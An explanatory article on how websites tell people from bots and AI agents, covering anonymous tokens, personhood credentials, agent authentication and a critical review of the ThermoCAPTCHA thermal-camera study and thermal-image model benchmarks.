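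Scores of this kind partly measure how familiar a visitor is to the provider, which is a problem for people who avoid tracking. According to Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, people who open a news site in a private window or shop through a VPN, which hides their internet address, get block pages, demands to register and repeated CAPTCHAs. Some sites ask them to turn off the VPN or supply an email address, which can enable the tracking they were trying to avoid.

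Familiarity also provides limited security. Ousat and colleagues argue that invisible checks must trust signals that ordinary people can easily provide, so attackers can obtain them too.

### Vendors that test their own products

Much of the published evidence on how well these systems detect AI agents comes from companies that sell competing products. A vendor that runs its own test can choose the bots, the tasks and the settings for its rivals' products, and it gains when those products fail. For example, Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* promotes the company's own detection product and states that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect AI agents in real browsers, illustrating this with a test of OpenAI's Operator agent.

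Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five systems on 150 bot sessions each. Roundtable's own product detected the most, over 86%, and the weakest detected 33%. The three systems that analysed visitors' behaviour did better than the two that relied mainly on device and network data, one of which was Turnstile. Roundtable acknowledges that it did not measure how often the systems flag real people. It also says its hCaptcha result is an upper bound, because a session counted as detected if the bot did not solve a puzzle it was shown, and many agents refused to try.

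Another vendor, Resemble AI, reported that its own product caught at least 98.8% of disguised AI agents, while six other bot-detection tools caught 3.1% to 14.8%. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, notes that the company did not give a sample size or an error rate for human visitors. A system that flagged every visitor would have come first in both Resemble AI's test and Roundtable's benchmark.

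Academic research supports the vendors' view that behaviour is useful evidence. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that behavioural signals were critical for reliably detecting AI agents, which use real browsers and so look much like people by other measures. But websites can't be sure how many agents they miss because, as Fortune (2026) points out, detection systems count only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern.

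### How a device vouches for its user

With attestation, a device or issuer provides a cryptographic statement about the device or its user, so the website doesn't have to infer that information from behaviour. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, can provide such a statement without revealing who the visitor is.

When someone opens a page, the website asks the browser for a token from an issuer the website trusts. The device generates a random number, disguises it and sends it to Apple, along with evidence that the device is genuine. Apple checks the device and its account, and makes sure it has not requested too many tokens. If these checks pass, Apple vouches for the device to the issuer, a separate company. The issuer signs the disguised number without learning which device it came from. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number,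 and sends the number and signature to the website as the token.

The disguise relies on a method called a blind signature. In a simplified version, the issuer has a public key (N, e) and a secret key d. The keys are chosen so that raising a number to the power e, then to the power d, and keeping only the remainder after division by N gives back the original number. To get a signature on m, the device picks a random r and sends m·rᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result, mᵈ·r. The device divides by r to get the signature, mᵈ. The website then checks that raising the signature to the power e gives m.

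In a small example, N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2. The device sends 7, the remainder when 5 × 2³ is divided by 33, and the issuer returns 28, the remainder for 7⁷. Dividing by 2 gives the signature 14, and the website can confirm that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise the pair 5 and 14 when the device uses it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

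| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | Which device and account want a token | Which website the token is for |
| Issuer | That Apple vouches for a device | Which device it is |
| Website | That a trusted issuer signed the token | Who the visitor is and where else they have been |

This privacy depends on Apple and the issuer keeping their information separate. Mozilla warns that they could track users if they worked together.

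A token also doesn't prove a person is present. A program running on a genuine iPhone can get one, so the protection comes from the cost of devices and the limit on tokens per device. If a device could get 100 tokens a day, an attacker would need 10,000 devices to get a million in a day.

### Visitors without an approved device

Mozilla objects to Private Access Tokens mainly because they require the manufacturer to have ultimate control over the user's device. If websites came to depend on them, people would need expensive hardware from one of a few companies to use the web normally. Their reach is limited for now because only Safari ever supported them, according to Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)*.

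Google's proposed Web Environment Integrity would have told websites which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using. Websites could then have admitted only approved browsers, which would have made it almost impossible to launch a new one. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023.

The dispute returned in 2026, when Google introduced a reCAPTCHA challenge that uses a QR code and a phone. Holwerda (2026) reports in *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services* that an Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play Services to complete the mobile check. This is a problem for people who use GrapheneOS or other versions of Android without Google's software, often for privacy. Doctorow (2026) objects in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* that the system will let companies block these users. *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative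 operating systems* (Consumer Rights Wiki, 2026) reports that some already have similar trouble with apps.

A provider could offer these visitors a different test. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google is trying out a hand-gesture check that switches to visual and audio puzzles if someone can't do it. As with audio CAPTCHAs, though, an attacker can choose whichever test is weaker.

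### Anonymous limits without approved hardware

Mozilla argues that websites don't need to know who their visitors are or what software they run. Most of the harm comes from bots acting on a scale no person could match, so it would be enough to limit how much each visitor can do. The limit must be tied to something scarce, or an attacker could evade it by creating new identities. This could be a trusted device, but a paid subscription or an account in good standing would also work.

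This is the idea behind Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced on 22 June 2026 with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. In Mozilla's description of the design, a site where someone already has an account or subscription gives that person's browser a batch of anonymous endorsements. When the person visits a new site, the browser exchanges one of these for a credential with a hidden balance. The new site can raise the balance after good behaviour, lower it after suspicious behaviour, or refuse to renew the credential. The site can check whether the visitor is within its limit, but it never sees the balance.

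A VPN company, for instance, could endorse its subscribers. A news site that now blocks the company's shared internet addresses could then limit each subscriber separately, without learning who they were. People with no endorsements could still get a credential by solving a CAPTCHA or creating an account, so PACT would not have to exclude them, but it would still have the weaknesses of those methods.

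The new site must not learn who issued the endorsement, because that could reveal where the visitor has an account. It therefore has to give every newcomer the same initial access, and Mozilla acknowledges that the site would have to set that access according to the least reliable endorser it accepts. If a free service endorsed accounts carelessly, attackers could collect endorsements there. Mozilla proposes combining encrypted reports from many visits to measure how much abuse comes through each endorser, without exposing individual visitors.

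Sources also disagree about what counts as scarce. Mozilla includes phone numbers and email addresses, while *Problems*, a web page on proof of personhood, says they are not scarce. They are certainly cheaper to acquire in bulk than phones, but a site could compensate by starting newcomers with a low limit.

Mozilla wants each site to choose which endorsers to trust, so that no manufacturer controls access. Sites may still prefer a few large, familiar companies, which would leave smaller ones with little influence. Manic (2026) confirmed in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that PACT was not in use at the end of July, and Mozilla says the system still needs a thorough privacy and security analysis.

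### One credential per person

PACT limits each credential, but one person can hold several subscriptions and accounts. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a stricter system in which a government or another trusted institution checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. The holder can prove to a website that they have it without revealing their name. Each website sees a different pseudonym, which stays the same on every visit. A site can therefore prevent a second account or enforce a ban, but sites can't link the holder's pseudonyms to each other.

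Adler and colleagues consider CAPTCHAs "inadequate against sophisticated AI" and strict identity checks too intrusive for many purposes. Their credential is meant to avoid both problems and doesn't have to involve biometrics.

World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, is a well-known system of this kind that does use biometrics. A spherical camera called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the pattern into a code. The system checks this code against earlier ones to prevent anyone from enrolling twice. The person's phone can then prove that its owner has enrolled without showing which enrolled person they are.

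This makes duplicate credentials difficult to obtain, but people can't replace their irises if the data leak. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered the company to stop collecting such data in Spain. The company replies that the Orb deletes the photographs by default and that websites never receive the iris code. People who live far from an Orb, or don't want a scan, would still need another way to prove they are human.

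Having several issuers would reduce dependence on any one company or government but also weaken the limit. With five independent issuers, one person could hold five credentials. That may be acceptable for a discussion forum, but not for an online vote.

Credentials can also be sold or lent. A CAPTCHA worker can solve thousands of puzzles, but each credential holder has only one identity to rent out, and a site can ban it. An attacker wanting 10,000 accounts on a site that allows one per person would have to recruit 10,000 people. That might not cost much in poor countries, so the limit makes abuse more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The website also can't tell whether the holder is at the keyboard or has given the credential to an AI agent.

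### Agents with a real customer behind them

An AI agent may be shopping for a real customer, and the shop may want the sale. Such agents are still a small part of automated traffic. PPC Land, citing the security company HUMAN, reports that they made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, far less than programs that collect training data or scrape pages. But they are concentrated on commercial sites. HUMAN found that shopping sites received 43.8% of agent traffic in June 2026, media sites 41.3% and travel sites 13.5%.

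Shops don't always want these agents, even when the customer does. hCaptcha (2026), which thinks agents should identify themselves, cites Amazon's letters to the AI company Perplexity about Comet, a browser that can shop for its users. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself when acting as an agent. Perplexity argued that an assistant working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. Even a perfect human-verification test would not have settled this dispute, because both companies knew Comet was software.

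Manic separates whether a visitor is a person from whether the visitor is allowed, two questions that websites had been able to treat as one. Websites don't want people whom spammers pay to open accounts, but they may welcome a travel agent's automated booking program.

A label identifying a visitor as an AI agent doesn't help much, because any program can use it. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a marketplace where bots posing as AI agents made 414,210 visits to try stolen passwords, while a real AI agent passed as an ordinary desktop browser. A site that admitted every visitor labelled as an agent would have let in those bots and might still have turned away a real agent that did not use the label.

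A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would make such labels harder to forge. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching secret key. A website can then check that a request came from that company's agent. The signature doesn't show that the agent's task is harmless. It also makes the agent easier to block, so a company that expects shops to block its agents has little reason to sign.

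*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes letting websites recognise wanted bots and limit their requests without tying each request to a particular sender. PACT could also cover agents. Mozilla suggests that an agent could carry its user's credential, so that the user would bear the consequences if it misbehaved, or that its operator could vouch for it. A ticket seller could then apply the same limit to a customer and the customer's agent without working out which of them was clicking.

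## Thermal cameras and other sensors as a test of human presence

Risk scores and credentials give a website information about a browser, a device or an account. A sensor can check for the visitor's body instead. ThermoCAPTCHA, which Paul and colleagues presented in March 2026, takes one picture with a heat-sensing camera and checks whether it shows a person, so the visitor has no puzzle to solve.

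### What a thermal camera records

An ordinary camera records reflected light, while a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off because they are warm. Thermal images therefore contain temperature instead of colour and texture (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026, *ThermEval*). Software turns the temperatures into shades of grey or an arbitrary set of colours.

The radiation from a surface grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If skin is at 33 °C, a wall is at 23 °C and both radiate equally well, the skin gives off about 14% more (306⁴ / 296⁴ ≈ 1.14), so the person stands out in a thermal image. A printed photograph of a face is a sheet of paper at room temperature, so the eyes and mouth do not appear.

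The contrast between a person and the background depends on the room's temperature. At 33 °C, a wall would give off about as much infrared as bare skin. Paul and colleagues ran their main test at 73 °F (23 °C). They also tried sunlit windows and warm appliances, but they report no test in a hot room.

### From one heat image to a token

The website embeds a script from the provider, as it would for reCAPTCHA. When the visitor submits a form, the browser takes one thermal picture and stops the camera. The script adds the time and a nonce, a random number meant to be used once. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. The provider's server checks the signature and rejects any picture that is more than two minutes old or reuses a nonce.

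A small detector called YOLOv4-tiny then checks the picture for people. It has 29 convolutional layers, while the full version has 137 layers, so it can run on cheap hardware. It draws a box around each human shape it finds and gives a confidence score. In the tests, a score above 0.50 counted as a person. On a server with a laptop processor and a modest graphics chip, the process took an average of 73.6 milliseconds from when the picture was submitted.

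Finally, the server issues a token that should work only for the visitor who passed the test, unlike an ordinary token. It contains a session number, a device fingerprint, a nonce and an expiry time, which the server checks against its records when the website redeems the token.

Paul and colleagues tried to use 1,600 valid tokens from a different device and session, and the server refused them all. It also refused 2,500 requests that the team had replayed, delayed or altered. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but the large number of trials is weaker evidence than it seems because the same rule rejects every mismatched token. The paper's proof that nobody can reuse a token elsewhere assumes that another device always differs in its session, fingerprint or user identifier.

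The token does not depend on heat. A provider could bind the tokens from a picture puzzle in the same way, without asking anyone to buy a camera, so the binding may be the more useful half of the design. Paul and colleagues suggest the visitor's internet address as one possible identifier, but a phone's address may change between the check and the purchase, so binding could also turn away some real customers.

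### How well the detector recognises people

The evidence comes from only 26 volunteers. Paul and colleagues took 11 thermal pictures of each person from different angles, 286 in all. They chose 176 for training and made 20 altered copies of each by rotating, shifting or zooming it, for a total of 3,520. They then tested the detector on 120 pictures, apparently the remaining 110 plus ten of warm objects. It got 116 right, or 96.7%. With a sample this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 92% to 99%.

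The paper gives two accounts of how the team separated the training and test pictures. An appendix says the team kept the 110 test pictures apart from the start. The main text says the team divided the altered copies into training, validation and test sets, in which case a picture could have been used in training and a slightly rotated copy of it in testing. The test results would then overstate how well the detector recognises new pictures.

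The paper's figures suggest that at least one test included such copies. To choose the best detector, the team compared four versions on pictures containing 745 labelled people, which is far more than 110 pictures of one person each could supply, and about a fifth of 3,520. The result of 116 out of 120 may still come from new pictures. The breakdown by viewing angle has exactly ten pictures for each position, as it would if the team had kept ten people out of training, but the team reports only that it picked the training pictures at random.

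In the comparison of versions, the chosen detector found 715 of the 745 people, but 212 of its 927 boxes were wrong, a precision of 77%. The detector is therefore less exact than the headline accuracy suggests, though this doesn't mean that 23% of empty rooms would pass. A box also counts as wrong if it fits a real person badly, and the comparison accepted boxes with a confidence as low as 0.25.

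The detector did even better in harder conditions. Nine people took pictures at distances of three to six feet, and nine took pictures at home beside sunny windows, near appliances, in dim rooms, from far away and with the body turned. It recognised a person in all 243 pictures, though its average confidence fell from 0.91 at three feet to 0.80 at six. Oddly, it had made four mistakes in 120 pictures under controlled conditions. Part of the explanation may be that several pictures of the same few people are much weaker evidence than the same number of pictures of different people.

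### Objects that are not people

False acceptances matter at least as much to a website. Paul and colleagues tested the detector on 80 thermal pictures without people, 20 each of robot vacuum cleaners, hot objects, cold objects and animals, and it accepted none of them. It also rejected printed faces and a heated mannequin, whose warmth was too diffuse to look like a body's, but the team did not report how many times they tried either.

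Zero acceptances in 80 trials are compatible with a true acceptance rate of almost 4%, and zero in 20 trials of any one kind of object are compatible with a rate of about 14%. An attacker would use whatever worked best, so the limit for a single kind matters more than the average. Even at 4%, a pass would take 25 attempts on average, which is not many if the site allows unlimited retries. The sample also consists mostly of household objects, so it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against someone who sets out to deceive it and keeps adjusting.

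Paul and colleagues tested one deliberate attack, adversarial perturbation, on 20 pictures. The detector made no mistakes when each pixel changed by 0.10 or less, one mistake at 0.20 and 16 at 0.50. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.10 is about six times the change that completely fooled the reCAPTCHA detector in Salman and Bicakci's experiment. But Paul and colleagues used a basic method that calculates the perturbation in one step, so the two results don't show that thermal pictures are harder to attack.

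### Fifty people and two different clocks

In the 50-person comparison with reCAPTCHA v2, each volunteer completed three checks with each system, in random order. An undergraduate who had not worked on the design ran the sessions.

| Participants | ThermoCAPTCHA: pass rate | ThermoCAPTCHA: seconds | reCAPTCHA: pass rate | reCAPTCHA: seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No visual impairment | 94.7% | 6.56 | 82.5% | 13.32 |
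| Visual impairment, with glasses | 96.8% | 6.75 | 70.6% | 14.50 |
| Visual impairment, without glasses | 95.2% | 7.36 | 48.4% | 19.95 |

Participants passed ThermoCAPTCHA at a higher rate than reCAPTCHA. The 30 people without impairments needed 95 attempts to pass ThermoCAPTCHA 90 times, and 109 to pass reCAPTCHA as often. The difference was much larger for people with impairments, as expected, because only reCAPTCHA requires looking at pictures. These participants probably had some sight, since the study sorts them by whether they wore glasses. A blind person would have to aim a camera without being able to check its picture, and the study does not show how well that works.

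The times are harder to interpret, and they don't establish that the thermal test takes half as long as reCAPTCHA. For reCAPTCHA, timing started when the challenge appeared. For ThermoCAPTCHA, according to the paper, it started when the browser submitted the thermal picture, which leaves out the time people needed to allow camera access and move into view. But the server needed less than a tenth of a second to process a picture, while the recorded times average more than six seconds, so either sending the picture was very slow or timing started earlier than the paper says.

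The test conditions also made reCAPTCHA look worse than it often is. Participants used private browsing, and the researchers cleared cookies between sessions, so Google had no history to recognise them by. On the student accounts service at Irvine, where most people saw only the checkbox, reCAPTCHA took 3.53 seconds on average, about half ThermoCAPTCHA's 6.56 seconds.

Among participants without impairments, 87% found the new test easier than reCAPTCHA, as did 75% of those with impairments. All participants used a camera that the researchers had supplied and set up.

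### Why better vision models do not help

ThermoCAPTCHA distinguishes people from bots by checking for a warm body in front of a thermal camera. A small detector can recognise a person in a fraction of a second. Picture puzzles depend on people perceiving something that programs miss, but ThermoCAPTCHA doesn't ask the visitor to recognise anything, so a stronger vision-language model gives an attacker no advantage.

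ThermoCAPTCHA falls outside the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, because a program that got past it would not solve any hard AI problem. The website receives only a file that should have come from a thermal camera, so a bot's lack of a body protects the site only if the file really came from one.

The signature shows that nobody altered the picture after signing, and the nonce and timestamp help to show that it is recent. Neither the signature nor checks on the file's format show that a genuine thermal sensor took the picture, although the format checks did reject all 80 ordinary photographs, synthetic images and screenshots that Paul and colleagues submitted.

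A thermal camera could sign each picture with its own secret key, as devices do in attestation, so that websites could check that the picture came from the camera. Paul and colleagues deliberately avoided relying on trusted hardware, which makes their system easier to adopt. If they required trusted cameras, websites would have to decide which camera makers to trust, and people with other cameras would be shut out, much as people whose phones run unapproved versions of Android are.

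### Few cameras and an ordinary fallback

Phones and laptops rarely have thermal cameras. Paul and colleagues say attachments cost as little as $38, but the one they cite records only 32 by 32 pixels, and they did not report testing their detector with it.

A visitor without a thermal camera gets an ordinary CAPTCHA instead. This avoids excluding people, but, as with audio challenges, the site is no safer than its weaker test. For now, the thermal option would mainly be a convenience for people who own the camera. A ticket seller could give them a higher purchase limit, but that would penalise everyone else for not buying a camera.

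The privacy case for the design also has weaknesses. Paul and colleagues chose heat over webcam pictures because they consider thermal images too coarse to identify anyone. Yet some of the papers they cite for this are about recognising people from thermal images of their faces and feet. Shrivastava and colleagues list a dataset that includes thermal images and was built for re-identifying people, and they name medical screening as another use of thermal cameras. A low-resolution thermal image reveals less than an ordinary photograph, but it may still contain information about a person's identity or health. ThermoCAPTCHA also collects the visitor's IP address and device fingerprint, which can be used to track the visitor regardless of what the camera records.

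### Thermal pictures as puzzles

A website could also show visitors a thermal image and ask a question about it, which wouldn't require a special camera. This test would again rely on a perceptual gap, so it would work only if people understood thermal images better than models do. Nobody appears to have tried it as a CAPTCHA, but several benchmarks provide some evidence of how well it would work.

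Early results looked promising for designers of thermal tests. *RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, 2025) paired 29 ordinary photographs, mostly of pipes, tanks and houses, with thermal pictures of the same scenes. Half of its 1,624 yes-or-no questions required the thermal picture, such as whether one tank was hotter than another. The best of 19 models got 67.3% of the thermal questions right, when guessing would get 50%. The questions came in sets of four, each testing one skill, and that model got a whole thermal set right only 17.2% of the time. GPT-4o scored 84.1% on questions about the ordinary photographs but 60.9% on the thermal questions.

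By the end of the year, models scored much higher on a different test. *IF-Bench* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested over 40 models on 680 questions about infrared images, each with four possible answers. The best model averaged 84.2%. Models often scored above 90% at naming the type of scene, but none exceeded 71% at counting objects or 69% at judging how they were arranged. Models have the same weaknesses with ordinary puzzles, so using thermal images may add little difficulty.

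Many of the questions don't require information about temperature. Zhang and colleagues used an image editor to turn the infrared pictures into ordinary-looking colour ones. When one small model received only the colour versions, its overall score barely fell, from 71.1% to 69.2%, though its score on interpreting thermal features fell from 58.9% to 50.0%. Giving models both versions, which an attacker could also do, raised the scores of all eight models tested, by up to 4.8 percentage points.

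Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, repeated the test with 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked them to explain their answers. On average, 36.9% of the correct answers came with explanations that did not use proper evidence from the picture, often because the model cited colour or texture. Two language models did the grading, and a model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer. A website marks only the answer to a CAPTCHA, so a model that guesses correctly from the shape of a car passes just like one that has compared temperatures.

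Neither *RGB-Th-Bench* nor *IF-Bench* reports how well people do, which is what a CAPTCHA designer most needs to know. Shrivastava and colleagues measured this on tasks that depend directly on temperature, and also trained a small model on such tasks.

| Task | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Small trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the temperatures of two people's body parts | 84% right | 74% right | 58% right |
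| Rank one person's forehead, chest and nose by temperature | 54% right | 61% right | 56% right |
| Read the temperature at a marked spot | off by 2.73 °C | off by 1.86 °C | off by 1.55 °C |
| Estimate the temperature of a body part | off by 2.04 °C | off by 1.47 °C | off by 1.03 °C |

People did better than machines only at comparing two people, and even there they were wrong about one time in six. A site that used this puzzle would turn away many visitors, and it would stop few bots because a random guess is right half the time. The other tasks would favor machines, since few people have practice with thermal pictures, whereas a program can look up a shade on the temperature scale.

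Training would probably remove people's remaining advantage. Chung, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Truly Understanding Multi-vision Sensor?*, trained a small model on about 600 pictures, a third of them thermal, and taught it to avoid plausible wrong answers as well as to give right ones. Its score on reasoning about thermal pictures rose from 66.7% to 87.4%. Ordinary training on correct answers alone raised it to 83.2%, so most of the gain didn't need a special method. *Thermo-VL* (2026) reports a smaller improvement on the thermal part of *RGB-Th-Bench*, from 60.8% to 69.2%. Thermal pictures are also becoming part of general training. *Beyond Omni* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on thermal captions, questions and counting tasks.

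### Motion, eyes and faces

Thermal cameras are rare, but nearly every phone has motion sensors. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021) surveys tests that use these sensors and divides them into two kinds. In the first, the sensor data are the evidence of human presence. Tapping a phone moves it slightly, and the test checks for that movement instead of relying on the touchscreen's report of a tap, which a bot can easily simulate. In the second, the sensor is only a means of input, as when the visitor tilts the phone to roll a ball through a game. A program that can work out the moves in such a game has solved most of the puzzle.

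*BeCAPTCHA* (2020) combines the touchscreen with the accelerometer, which measures changes in motion. The visitor swipes a button to the right, and the system calculates features such as the swipe's duration, angle and average speed. One feature divides the length of the finger's path by the straight-line distance between its ends. The result is 1 for a straight swipe and 1.2 for one that travels 12 centimetres to cover 10. The designers tested the system on real swipes and artificial imitations, assuming that an attacker could also imitate the sensor signals.

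Eye tracking has served mainly as an input method. In EYE-CAPTCHA (2017), the visitor solves a simple sum, finds the answer on the screen and moves it to the centre with their eyes. A program can easily solve the sum, so any security has to come from the eye tracker. Paul and colleagues argue that many tests based on thinking or movement are hard to use for older people and those with cognitive or physical impairments.

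A face liveness check looks for signs that the camera is seeing a real face and not a picture. In one system, FaceRevelio, the phone's screen casts changing patterns of light on the face while the front camera records the reflections. The program uses these reflections to reconstruct the rough shape of the face, and it can detect a photograph because a photograph is flat. Strong daylight or anything covering the face can interfere with the method. A thermal camera does not depend on lighting or need to see facial features, but FaceRevelio uses a camera that most people already own.

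Each of these tests collects something different about the visitor:

| Test | Evidence of a person | Privacy cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermal picture | Body heat in a human shape | A coarse picture of the body, possibly with clues to identity or health |
| Tap, tilt or swipe | Movement of the phone or finger | Habits of movement that could help to track someone |
| Eye tracking | Eye movements in response to the screen | A record of where the person looks, and often a view of the eyes |
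| Face liveness | The shape of a face under changing light | A recognisable picture of the face |

How much privacy users lose depends partly on where the processing happens. A phone that checks a face on the device and sends the website only the result reveals much less than one that uploads the picture, but the website's operator then has to trust the phone. Paul and colleagues rejected behavioural data, such as movement data, along with webcam pictures because both could allow long-term tracking.

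It is not clear which of these sensors best separates people from bots. Paul and colleagues compared ThermoCAPTCHA only with reCAPTCHA, and the motion, eye and face systems are meant to stop different attackers and require different things of the user. ThermoCAPTCHA's 94.7% pass rate therefore can't be used to rank it against them.

### Present, acting and welcome

Even a perfect sensor could establish only that a living person is near the device. A website's operator may also want to know whether that person is the one filling in the form, and whether to accept them as a customer.

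Cloudflare tried replacing CAPTCHAs with hardware security keys, small devices that a user plugs into a computer and touches. The key then sends proof that it came from a trusted manufacturer. This takes about five seconds and reveals no fingerprint or face. But Meunier, in *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs*, concedes that a drinking bird, a toy that keeps dipping its beak, could press the sensor. Cloudflare answered that the key's hardware would make the bird slower than a professional solving service. The key therefore limited how fast a machine could pass the test, but it could not guarantee that a person had touched the sensor.

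ThermoCAPTCHA would stop the bird, but it has a similar limitation. It takes a picture when the form is submitted, which doesn't show who or what filled it in. Someone may be reading at their desk while an AI agent shops for them in another window. The thermal test would correctly detect a person, but the website might wrongly treat that person as the shopper. A tap test comes closer to detecting action because the tap itself moves the phone, but it covers only that tap and not the rest of the visit.

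*Making Defeating CAPTCHAs Harder for Bots* (2017) suggested using phone sensors as evidence that a user is human, but concluded that future tests would also have to tell genuine users from paid solvers. None of the sensors described here would do that, because a worker at a solving service is also warm, moves naturally and has a real face.

ThermoCAPTCHA's bound token helps a little against paid human solvers. If it works as intended, a worker has to complete the whole sign-up or purchase on the device that passed the check, because the token can't be sent to a customer's bot. That takes longer than solving one puzzle and should cost the customer more. The token would not stop a ticket reseller who passes the thermal check and buys the tickets personally.
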